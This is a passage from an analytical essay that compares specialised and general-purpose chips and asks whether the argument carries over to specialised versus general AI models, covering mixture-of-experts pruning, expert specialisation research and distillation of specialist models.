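He attributes this to customers wanting incompatible things. Custom chips are faster, use less power and make a product harder for competitors to copy, while standard chips cost less upfront and reach the market sooner. When new design tools make custom chips cheaper, the industry moves towards them until development costs and delays drive it back to standard chips.

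These pressures are real, but they don't have to produce a ten-year cycle. Whether a decade is labelled standard or custom also depends on which chips one looks at. According to Thompson and Spanuth, general-purpose processors dominated computing until at least the mid-2000s, a period that includes the whole custom decade from 1987. The chips of 1997–2007 count as standard, although Makimoto describes them as standard to manufacture and custom in use.

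His forecast for 2017–2027 was about half right. He expected custom design to become too expensive for many applications, and most AI developers do rent or buy GPUs. But Google and Amazon were large enough to pay for their own designs.

### Chips that stayed narrow

A Bitcoin miner applies one fixed function, SHA-256, to slightly different inputs until a result meets the network's target. Miners started with CPUs, moved to GPUs, then to FPGAs (chips whose circuits the buyer can rearrange), and finally to ASICs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), found that the best ASICs did about 600,000 times as much hashing per unit of chip area as an early CPU miner. Electricity was the main cost, and in 2018 miners were using about 73 terawatt-hours a year, more than Austria.

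Video chips have lasted for a similar reason. Published standards such as H.264 fix the calculation, and a huge number of devices have to follow them, so a decoder stays useful for years. Phones rely on specialised circuits too, and Makimoto credits Apple's custom A5 and A6 chips with much of the strength of the iPhone and iPad. But a phone chip combines general-purpose processors with blocks for video, graphics and the camera, so the video decoder is still a specialised circuit but no longer a separate product.

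### Cell and ClearSpeed

The Cell processor in the PlayStation 3 had one ordinary core and eight smaller ones for heavy calculation, of which the console used seven. Each small core could work directly on only 256 kilobytes of its own memory. An ordinary CPU copies data into nearby memory automatically, but on Cell the programmer had to write instructions to copy each block in and out, and time the copying so that the core didn't sit idle. The small cores also used different instructions from the main one. A game that didn't use the small cores left most of the chip unused, but much of the work of programming them was useless on any other machine.

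ClearSpeed, a British company, sold accelerator boards for scientific computing. Its CSX600 chip had 96 small processors, each with 6 kilobytes of memory, that all executed the same instruction on different data. Programmers used the company's own version of C and had to mark whether a variable was shared or had a separate copy in every processor. In 2006 the Tokyo Institute of Technology installed hundreds of ClearSpeed boards in its TSUBAME supercomputer. The institute added Nvidia GPUs in 2008, and the machine's 2010 successor used GPUs instead of ClearSpeed boards.

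Programming difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because early CUDA was hard too. Programmers also had to split up the work and think about where to keep the data. But a student could learn CUDA on a gaming card, the program would usually run on the next card as well, and sales to gamers paid for its development. Programming Cell and ClearSpeed took comparable effort, and there were far fewer machines the resulting programs could run on.

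### How much of the progress came from better transistors?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff asked how much specialised chips improve through better design and how much they owe to the transistors inside them. Using data on 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, they estimated how much faster a chip should become from having more and better transistors. They then divided the measured improvement by that estimate:

return from specialisation = measured improvement / improvement expected from transistors

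Bitcoin ASICs became 510 times as fast per unit of area between 2012 and 2016. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only about 1.7 for everything else.

| Application | Measured improvement in speed | Return from specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Video decoding on ASICs | Up to 64-fold | Below 1 for the fastest chips |
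| Game graphics on GPUs | 13- to 16-fold | 1.0- to 1.6-fold |
| Image-recognition networks on FPGAs | Up to 24-fold | Up to 6-fold |

A return below 1 means that designers got less out of each transistor than before. One of the newest video decoders had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest, and the transistors were also faster, but the decoder's speed didn't rise in proportion.

The "accelerator wall" is the point at which a specialised chip stops improving because transistors have stopped improving and designers have run out of better ways to arrange them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff point out in Computer Architecture Today that the calculations best suited to specialised chips are simple, stable and highly parallel, and that these same properties also help designers soon find a nearly optimal design. Neural networks were the exception in their data, because researchers were still inventing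 better methods.

Their forecasts are partly out of date, because they assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at the 5-nanometre generation, and manufacturers have since gone further. On that assumption, they projected that GPUs would draw games at most 2.5 times as fast as before. More importantly, the wall doesn't mean that general-purpose chips will catch up. The return from specialisation in the table compares newer specialised chips with older ones, so it leaves out the initial jump from a CPU. For Bitcoin, that jump was about a thousandfold even with the slowest ASIC. CPUs depend on the same transistors, so if those stop improving, the gap could stay the same.

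For AI, design has recently mattered more than transistors, as Nvidia's breakdown of its own thousandfold gain showed. *Defying Moore*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It divides a workload's running time according to what limits it. For a typical language model, arithmetic limits 64% of the time, memory bandwidth 26% and delays 10%. Moving a design from 12-nanometre to 3-nanometre manufacturing speeds up the arithmetic about 14.5 times. If the part limited by delays improves with the square root of transistor density, it becomes about 2.6 times as fast. The part limited by memory bandwidth doesn't change, because faster transistors on the processor don't make the memory faster. The overall speed-up is therefore:

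1 / (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

Even if arithmetic and delays took no time, the speed-up would be less than fourfold. The article also proposes a 12-nanometre design, Galileo, which beat Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100 in its modelling. A real chip might do worse, but the share of time spent waiting for memory still limits how much new transistors can add.

### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

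Nvidia still supplies most of the world's AI computing power, and Google's TPU is the only custom chip with a large share. Computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives these figures for the last quarter of 2025.

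| Company | Type of chip | Shipments in H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPU | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | Custom (TPU) | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | GPU | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | Custom (Trainium, Inferentia) | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Custom (Ascend) | 132,000 | 2.9% |

GPUs therefore made up about 71% of the total. All such figures are estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* database uses the same unit, says most of its ranges span a factor of about two and that it is least sure of its figures for Amazon. Meta and Microsoft also have custom chips, but Epoch AI says they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

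TPU production has grown quickly since then. Josh You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom, which handles production for Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips had roughly twice the computing power of Google's shipments three quarters earlier. But You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* puts growth in the whole market at about the same rate. If that trend continued through 2026, Google's share was still a little over a fifth. Shilov (2026), in *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*, reports that one analyst expects Google's share to become much larger.

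A few very large companies account for most custom chips. Google alone held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that Google uses TPUs to train its Gemini models and has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of them. Anthropic also runs Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers elsewhere mostly use Nvidia chips, which Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects will account for 91% of the chip citations it tracks in open AI research this year.

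The two kinds of chip have also become more alike. Google's first TPU could only run neural networks that were already trained, but later TPUs can also train them. GPUs have gained tensor cores and shorter number formats.

Some companies now make separate chips for training and inference. Training processes a lot of text at once, so arithmetic speed usually matters most. When a model generates an answer, it rereads its weights from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more. In April 2026, Google announced two designs for its eighth generation of TPUs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Nvidia spent $20 billion on a deal for the staff and technology of Groq, whose chips are built for fast inference, and OpenAI runs some of its inference on chips from Cerebras.

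Product names can mislead, since Trainium runs finished models as well as training them. Counting H100-equivalents can also mislead. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

AI agents may also have revived demand for CPUs. An agent that writes a program has to run it, and may also open web pages and search databases, all of which is ordinary CPU work. Intel and AMD have told investors that agents are increasing demand for their server CPUs, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. In February 2026 Meta agreed to buy Nvidia CPUs for servers without GPUs, which is better evidence because Meta is spending its own money. Even Nvidia's main AI systems contain one CPU for every two GPUs, according to Epoch AI. CPUs and GPUs do different parts of the same job, so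 none of this shows that CPUs are taking AI calculations back from GPUs.

### One model per chip

Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, has taken specialisation further than any of these companies. In February 2026 it announced the HC1, a chip with the weights of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into its circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory, which removes the main bottleneck in inference. Taalas reported about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's measurements of an Nvidia B300 work out at about 465 tokens a second for one user, with a model about a fifth of the size. The test conditions differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30-fold.

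To reach this speed, Taalas stored the weights at very low precision, which it acknowledged makes the answers somewhat worse. Each chip also holds only 8 billion parameters, so a model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 350 chips.

The greatest risk is that the model becomes outdated. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, so the model was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. Owners can adapt the model slightly with small sets of extra weights, but they can't replace it. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia data-centre chip at three to six years, and a GPU can run a new model on the day it is released. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months, but chips already in use would still run the old model.

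### What the record predicts

CPU makers will probably keep building widely used small AI circuits into their processors. Most new laptop processors already include a unit for neural networks. Data-centre AI chips are too large and need too much memory bandwidth to be built into CPUs soon.

It is harder to predict how narrow those large chips will become. The narrow chips that lasted perform a calculation fixed by something outside the chip company, such as the Bitcoin protocol or a video standard. AI has no such standard, but multiplying large grids of numbers has remained the main work of neural networks through many changes of design, so a chip like the TPU is a fairly safe investment. The success of a chip built for one model depends on buyers still wanting that model in several years. It could be profitable for simple tasks where an old model is good enough, and some buyers may accept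 a model a few years behind to get 17,000 tokens a second.

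## Does the argument from hardware carry over to AI models?

The argument carries over fairly well to the cost of running a model and poorly to the quality of its answers. A general-purpose model contains parameters that a given task hardly uses, though many large models now skip most of their parameters. A model can also get better at one task by learning others.

### How much of a general model goes unused?

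A CPU uses energy to fetch and decode every instruction, on top of the energy it uses for the calculation itself. The closest equivalent in a language model is multiplying by parameters that contribute nothing to the task. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the chip does these multiplications anyway.

A mixture of experts avoids most of these multiplications. Each layer of a standard language model has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores every expert. Only the highest-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The next layer has its own router and experts.

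Developers train the router and the experts together, usually with a correction that spreads tokens among the experts so that none goes unused. They don't normally assign the experts to subjects, despite the name.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much this saves. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each expert works with vectors of 7,168 numbers and has an inner width of 3,072. It contains three grids of that size:

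3 × 7,168 × 3,072 ≈ 66 million parameters

Each of the model's 61 layers has 384 experts for the router to choose from, plus one that always runs. The router picks six, so seven run for each token.

All experts: 61 × 385 × 66 million ≈ 1.55 trillion parameters

Experts used for one token: 61 × 7 × 66 million ≈ 28 billion parameters

The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3%, including attention and the other parts that every token uses. A dense model of the same size would need roughly 33 times as many multiplications with its parameters per token.

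The other 97% still takes up memory because, as *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) points out, all the experts have to stay loaded even though each token uses only a few. This matters less to a company that serves thousands of people at once, because an expert that isn't needed for one person's token is probably in use for someone else's. On a laptop with a single user, most of the memory holds parameters that are not in use at any given moment.

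DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Comparing it with the larger model gives some idea of what the extra parameters are for. The table compares the two base models, before fine-tuning.

| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts (FACTS Parametric) | 33.9 | 62.6 |
| Recalling facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 69.5 | 76.8 |
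| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.8 | 92.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 86.9 | 87.5 |

V4-Pro, the larger model, recalls far more facts but is only slightly better at school mathematics and mixed reasoning. Someone who wants help with school mathematics would therefore pay for a lot of stored knowledge they never use. However, V4-Pro also does more calculation per token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of storing more knowledge.

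### What happens when someone removes the unused experts?

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) tested the idea of waste directly. Jha ran about 3 million tokens, mostly from programming tasks, through the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, measured how much each expert contributed, and then deleted the least useful 128 of the 256 experts in every layer.

On HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems, the smaller model solved 89.6% and the full model 89.0%. On the 378 problems of MBPP+, the smaller model solved 72.8% and the full model 77.2%. The smaller model got much worse outside programming. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 12.0 on general conversation, up from 5.2 for the full model, but on code it rose only from 5.4 to 5.5. So about half of the experts did little for programming, much as one would expect from the hardware argument.

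Some of that spare capacity may not be specific to any subject. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that about half the experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss models could be removed without lowering scores, and that the pattern was similar in every subject category.

The experts that a programmer needs aren't mainly programming experts, either. When Jha kept the half whose contribution was most specific to programming, the model solved only 20% of the HumanEval+ problems, about as few as when experts were deleted at random. It had lost the experts that contribute to every kind of text, including code. These general experts do much of the model's computation, unlike a CPU's control circuits, which do none of the arithmetic.

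Deleting experts also didn't make the model generate text faster, because the router still picked eight for each token. It only reduced memory use, and Jha found that storing the full, general model's parameters less precisely was usually a better way to save memory. At about 3 bits per parameter, the full model took up 17.1 gigabytes and scored 77.5% on MBPP+. The halved model at 8 bits took up 19.75 gigabytes and scored 72.8%. Deleting experts was better only when memory was too small for the 3-bit version, and then only on HumanEval+.

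### Do experts specialise by subject?

If each expert handled one subject, a mixture of experts would be much like a collection of specialised models. Researchers disagree about how far experts specialise by subject.

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, looked for mathematics experts in ten models of 3.8 to 120 billion parameters. They estimated which tokens in a set of mathematics questions mattered most to the model, then scored each expert by how often it ran on mathematics and how strongly it favoured those tokens. They then tripled the router's weight for the top-scoring expert, without retraining. All ten models answered more questions correctly, with gains of 3% to 45%.

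They also boosted about 1% of the experts in four models and tested the models on mathematics, biology, physics and chemistry. Average accuracy rose by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points. The largest gain was 29 points, for gpt-oss-120b in chemistry, but the model started at an oddly low 50%, and ordinary fine-tuning raised its score just as much. The method is also sensitive to its settings. With gpt-oss-20b in biology, boosting 20 experts raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while boosting 10 lowered it to 73.3%, so some of the smaller gains may come from choosing the setting that happened to score best. The results are decent evidence that some experts matter more than others for a subject, but Do and colleagues didn't test whether a model could work without the rest.

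Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. In three models and nine subject areas, they found a "standing committee" of two to five experts per layer that received up to 70% of the router's weight whatever the subject. Suppressing the committee in any one of the layers they highlight cut DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They didn't systematically compare this with suppressing other experts. They also generally recorded the router's weights at the last token of each multiple-choice question, and the end of a law question may look much like the end of a chemistry question.

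Over longer passages, however, expert use differs between code and Wikipedia text. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded the router's choices over 500,000 tokens of each. The 64 most-used experts for code and the 64 most-used for Wikipedia overlapped by 16%, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. For each kind of text, they identified the most important 6.25% of neurons, the individual units inside each expert. These sets overlapped by 58–74% between two samples of the same kind and by 15–24% between different kinds, which is still well above the 6% expected by chance. The sets for multiple-choice and open-ended tasks in the same category overlapped by only about 35%,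 which may partly explain why a study based mainly on multiple-choice questions found so much sharing. On this account, specialised neurons are spread across experts that also serve other subjects, so there is no whole expert for law that a law firm could keep while deleting the others.

Developers can train a model to be easier to divide into specialised models. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, made all the tokens in a document draw on the same limited pool of experts during training. With only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, their model lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy, while an ordinary mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data lost 10. The two full models performed about equally well. Both were small, with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. If the method works at larger sizes, companies could extract specialised models from a general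 one at little extra training cost.

### Breadth can help a model

Researchers have found that training a model on one field can improve it in some others, though not all. A CPU, by contrast, doesn't get better at encoding video by running spreadsheets.

Sales of general-purpose chips to many kinds of customers pay for the next generation of chips. Developers of general models fund new models in the same way, but unlike chips, the models also learn from the variety of tasks.

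DeepSeek used specialisation as a step towards a general model. It trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions, all from the same general base. It then used distillation to combine their abilities in one model, which it released. Specialised chips can't be merged this way, because a chip that both encodes video and mines Bitcoin needs room for both sets of circuits, whereas training can fit several skills into the same parameters.

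V4-Flash's low scores for recalling facts suggest that a small model can't store everything in its training data, so a developer who cares about one field might reasonably use the model's limited capacity for that field. This is the strongest argument for specialising a small model, and it gets weaker as models grow.

### Chips specialise in operations, not subjects

GPUs and TPUs are specialised in multiplying large grids of numbers, an operation used in many subjects. Besides neural networks, GPUs speed up seismic surveys for oil companies and simulations of molecules, according to Thompson and Spanuth. A medical or legal model is specialised in a subject, but it does the same kinds of multiplication as any other language model. If two models have the same size and design, a GPU takes as long to produce a token of legal advice as a token of poetry.

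The history of GPUs therefore fits models for fixed, repetitive tasks better than models that specialise in a field, which it doesn't particularly support. Checking messages against a list of safety labels is like encoding video because the input and output always have the same form and the developer can leave out whatever the task never needs. Legal work is much less predictable. For example, a lawsuit over a faulty pacemaker may require knowledge of medicine, engineering and accounting.

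A system such as AlphaFold is closer to an ASIC because its developers changed the calculations themselves to suit the problem. Most companies that sell a "specialised model" have only fine-tuned a standard one.

### Ceze's examples

Three of the four models that Ceze names in VentureBeat are small general-purpose models, and he calls two of them only "capable smaller models". These three are evidence that a small model may be enough, not that a specialised one is better.

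Even CodeLlama, the one specialised model, can't be used to test the two claims separately. Meta made it by training Llama 2 further on code, which left the number of parameters essentially unchanged. CodeLlama costs less to run than GPT-4 because it is smaller, and the training on code can only have affected its answers. Measuring what specialisation added would require comparing CodeLlama with a Llama 2 model of the same size.

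Ceze's explanation from physics has a similar problem. According to the article, "simpler operations demand fewer electrons". This is true of chips, since an ASIC does the same addition as a CPU with much less overhead. But a small model's operations are no simpler than a large model's. At the same precision and on the same chip, each multiplication takes about as much energy in Llama-2-7B as in GPT-4. The small model does fewer of them, and may give a worse answer as a result.

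The rumour that GPT-4 had trillions of parameters is also weak evidence of what it cost to run. Ceze describes them as spread across an "ensemble of models", and if GPT-4 ran only a few of its parts at a time, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does, most of those parameters would have been unused for any given token. The practical advice to use small models for simple jobs and large ones for hard jobs may still be right, but it doesn't depend on specialisation.

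### The fixed cost is much lower for models

Fixed costs are a weaker objection to specialised models than to specialised chips. Designing a custom chip costs tens of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning a small model can take a few hours on one machine. For example, Jha deleted three-quarters of Qwen's experts, which lowered its HumanEval+ score from 89.0% to 78.7%, and then trained the smaller model on 1,863 answers written by the full model. The training took less than three hours on a single small machine and raised the score to 84.1%.

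Thompson and Spanuth's rule required about 81,000 chips to justify a $30 million design that doubles the speed, if general chips improve by 8% a year. A $3,000 design would need only about eight chips. Specialised models can therefore make sense for organisations that could never afford a custom chip.

Trying a specialised model is also less of a commitment than trying a specialised chip. The chip may require a company to rewrite its software, but a fine-tuned language model still takes in and produces text, so the company can replace it fairly easily.

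Computing time is only part of the cost. Developers also have to collect good examples and check the results, and they may have to repeat much of this work for the next base model. The rule for choosing experts that worked best on Qwen did 13 points worse than another rule on Google's Gemma 4, so Jha concluded that developers must test each model separately.

Fine-tuning is also cheap only because someone else has already paid to train the general model. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens before specialising it in anything. If companies stopped releasing open-weight models, most developers of specialised models would have a far higher fixed cost or have to rely on whatever fine-tuning the owners of closed models allowed.

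The savings are smaller too, because specialising a model lowers its running cost only if the buyer can then use a smaller model or get an acceptable answer in fewer tokens. General models are also improving quickly, which leaves less time for any saving to repay the fixed cost.

### Specialised chips made large general models possible

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, with an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's best entry. Interest in neural networks had faded in the 1990s, partly because even modest ones needed more calculation than the computers of the time could do. AlexNet's developers trained it on GPUs, which, according to Thompson and Spanuth, let them use a much larger network.

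In the 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were a main example. The main methods behind deep neural networks existed decades before 2012, but they became practical only with graphics chips, which were developed for video games.

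Large language models depend on the same kind of hardware. Fast matrix multiplication let developers train ever larger networks on ever broader data, so specialised chips helped models become more general. This shows that specialised hardware doesn't have to lead to specialised models. It doesn't refute the case for specialised models, which run on the same chips. AlexNet, for example, was a specialised model that could only label images.

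Hooker also warned that as chips become more specialised, ideas that don't fit them become more expensive to pursue. This doesn't affect a fine-tuned language model, because it does the same calculations as the original. But a model with an unusual architecture may run slowly on chips built for ordinary architectures, which makes the deepest kind of specialisation more expensive.

### Which parts of the argument survive?

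A CPU and an ASIC that run the same calculation get the same result, apart from rounding. The history of chips is therefore evidence about speed and cost, and it can't show that a specialised model will give better answers than a frontier model. That claim needs separate support, such as data that the frontier developers don't have or an architecture that fits the problem unusually well.

The claim about cost carries over to AI models in a narrower form. When a task is repetitive and has a clear standard of quality, it makes sense to run the smallest model that meets the standard. Fine-tuning is a cheap way to help a small model get there. The case for specialising is strongest for people who run models on their own devices, where unused parameters take up scarce memory. There is little reason to specialise when a small general-purpose model already meets the standard.

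## How do general models acquire specialised skills?

General-purpose models learn some specialised skills from broad training data, and others because their developers train them for particular fields, much as developers of specialised models do. How a general model acquires a skill affects how long a specialised model can keep its lead, because broader training can improve a model in many fields at once, while training for particular fields takes separate work in each.

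### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument that general models will outperform specialised ones comes from Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a field. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, but researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount. Building in what they know about chess or speech helps at first, but then progress levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them using search or learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can keep improving with more computation.

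The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later did better with even less built-in knowledge.

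None of these examples shows a broad model beating a narrow one. The chess program used a general method, but it could only play chess and ran on special hardware. The bitter lesson therefore does not clearly count against fine-tuned models, because they also learn from data instead of following rules that experts wrote. Human knowledge affects which examples their developers choose and which answers they reward, but frontier developers make the same kinds of choices.

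Sutton's lesson is more of a warning to developers who spend years on techniques that work in only one field. As he points out, they can't spend that time on methods that will improve as computation gets cheaper.

### What breadth provides

The public web contains medical papers, court judgments and programming manuals, so a model trained on it learns something about medicine, law and programming even if nobody planned for those fields. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits this material with making language models far more general than earlier AI systems.

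Some of this knowledge may be shared across fields. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* reports nine components of the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B that helped it recognise both medical and materials-science jargon but were less useful for ordinary yes-or-no questions about a text. One of them, used alone, identified materials-science jargon with 77% accuracy, slightly above the full model's 74%. Its accuracy on medical jargon was only 56%, where guessing would give 50%, so the evidence for a general ability to recognise jargon is weak.

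Learning one task can also help with another, an effect called transfer. In *LitBench*, Varvarigos, Bui and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on tasks based on scientific papers, such as writing a title for an abstract or choosing which paper to cite. Some versions learned a single task and others learned all of them. In each of three scientific fields, the version trained on all the tasks did better than the single-task versions at all four writing tasks, but by no more than about 0.02 on a similarity score that runs up to 1. It was 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points worse at recommending papers to cite.

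### Training for particular fields

Ng thinks progress became harder once the leading laboratories had used nearly all the open text on the web. To make a model handle a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare, researchers may now have to find or generate a lot of data on the subject, remove duplicates and bad text, and paraphrase what remains. Laboratories also buy data from companies such as Surge AI and Mercor, which pay doctors, lawyers and other experts to write questions and grade answers. For a skill like using a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments where the model can practise by reinforcement learning, which Ng describes as even more laborious.

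GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, is a possible example of this piecemeal progress. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-5.4* that it focused on spreadsheets, presentations and documents. On the company's own test of the spreadsheet models that a junior investment banker might build, GPT-5.4 scored 87.3%, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. But on FinanceAgent, another test of financial work, the score fell from 59.5% to 56.0%. If GPT-5.4 had become better at finance in general, it would probably have improved on both tests.

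OpenAI attributes GPT-5.4's improvement at operating a desktop computer partly to better general visual perception. The model completed 75.0% of the tasks in a test of this skill, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2.

If Ng is right, a frontier model is partly a collection of specialisations that share one set of parameters. Its developers have to decide that a field is worth the work, because the model doesn't learn it automatically as it grows. They may reasonably ignore a field with few customers.

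### Folding specialised models back in

OpenAI has twice dropped its separate programming models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5*, the company shut down its first Codex model in 2023 in favour of general-purpose ones, then revived the name in May 2025 with a model based on its o3 reasoning model. The last Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 took over its role a month later. In April, Romain Huet of OpenAI confirmed that there was "no separate coding line anymore", in a post that Willison quoted. OpenAI's AI programming software, also called Codex, still exists and can now use the general-purpose model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2*.

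OpenAI dropped its specialised model, GPT-5.3-Codex, while it still led the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on one of two programming tests. One reason OpenAI gave was to make choosing a model simpler. By its own figures, GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% to GPT-5.3-Codex's 56.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, but 75.1% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line. These results are more mixed than the programmer Simon Willison (2026) suggested on the day of GPT-5.4's release, when he wrote that it beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks.

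Other developers have published methods similar to the one DeepSeek used for V4, training copies of one model in different fields and then using them as teachers for a single student. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly do this. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) explains why developers don't just train one model on everything by reinforcement learning. Changes that help in one field may conflict with those that help in another if the model learns them together, and the result may depend on the order if it learns them one after another.

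The student writes its own answers. At each token, training reduces the gap between the student's probabilities, p, and those of the teacher for that field, q:

gap = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the teacher gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the student gives each 50%, the gap is 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the gap falls to 0.04.

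Liang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combined six specialised models in this way. The table gives average test scores.

| Ability | Before specialising | Specialised model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.7 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| Perception | 59.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| Business tasks using tools | 72.9 | 74.6 | 74.3 |
| Business understanding | 76.9 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
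| General reasoning | 75.3 | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Domain reasoning | 64.5 | 69.6 | 68.8 |

The combined model is the same size as each of the six specialised models and keeps 97% of their average gain, which was only 3.6 points. The scores for four of the six abilities come from private company tests, so outsiders can't check them.

Simpler methods did much worse. Averaging the parameters of all the models kept 24% of the gain. A basic version of the teaching method kept 30%, and it left the model 3.6 points worse at business tasks than before any specialising. To get to 97%, Liang and colleagues started from the averaged model, chose questions that a teacher could answer and the original model couldn't, and gave every teacher equal weight. They also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher, to stop the student from drifting too far. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026)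 reports a similar failure of simple arithmetic, in which adding together the parameter changes from a mathematics model and a programming model produced a model that was worse at competition mathematics than the mathematics model alone.

A combined model can also beat all its teachers. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student model learned from four teachers, each trained on one kind of reasoning task. The student averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the teachers, and beat each teacher at that teacher's own task. Its training also rewarded correct answers, so it could keep improving after it had learned the teachers' skills.

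OpenAI has done the opposite in biology. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* (2026) describes a separate model for the life sciences, which the company made available to eligible organisations worldwide in September. On OpenAI's own tests, the model beat GPT-5.5 by 27.5% to 25.1% in medicinal chemistry, 21.6% to 20.4% in genomics and 63.2% to 55.8% in laboratory work. The first two leads are small enough that an ordinary update to the general model could erase them. OpenAI may still want a separate model because it restricts access to organisations with strong safety oversight, which is easier if the biological abilities aren't in the model everyone uses.

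### Interference and forgetting

A general-purpose model has to fit all its skills into a limited number of parameters. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook described this problem in models trained on up to 100 languages. When they added languages without making the model larger, languages with little text of their own benefited at first from the others. Past a certain point, adding more languages made the results worse overall. They called this the "curse of multilinguality" and found that making the model larger reduced it.

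Such interference occurred recently when the basic teaching method made Kuaishou's model worse at business tasks. It should affect larger models less, but every new field still competes with the others for a share of the training.

Specialised models have a related problem called forgetting. Training on one field changes whatever parameters reduce errors in that field and does nothing to protect skills the new data doesn't use. Before making its six specialised models, Kuaishou trained the general-purpose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B further to get a common starting point. That raised the score for domain reasoning from 39.4 to 64.5 but lowered the score for general reasoning from 77.1 to 75.3. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports a similar trade-off among five models that work with images, each of which was the best in its own field and behind the others elsewhere. *On the Generalization Limitation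 of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) also warns that specialised teachers may forget other skills.

Forgetting matters little to a hospital that only wants a model to label X-ray reports. It matters more if the specialised task depends on a general skill that got worse. The usual remedy is to mix general data into the specialised training data.

### Experiments with models of equal size

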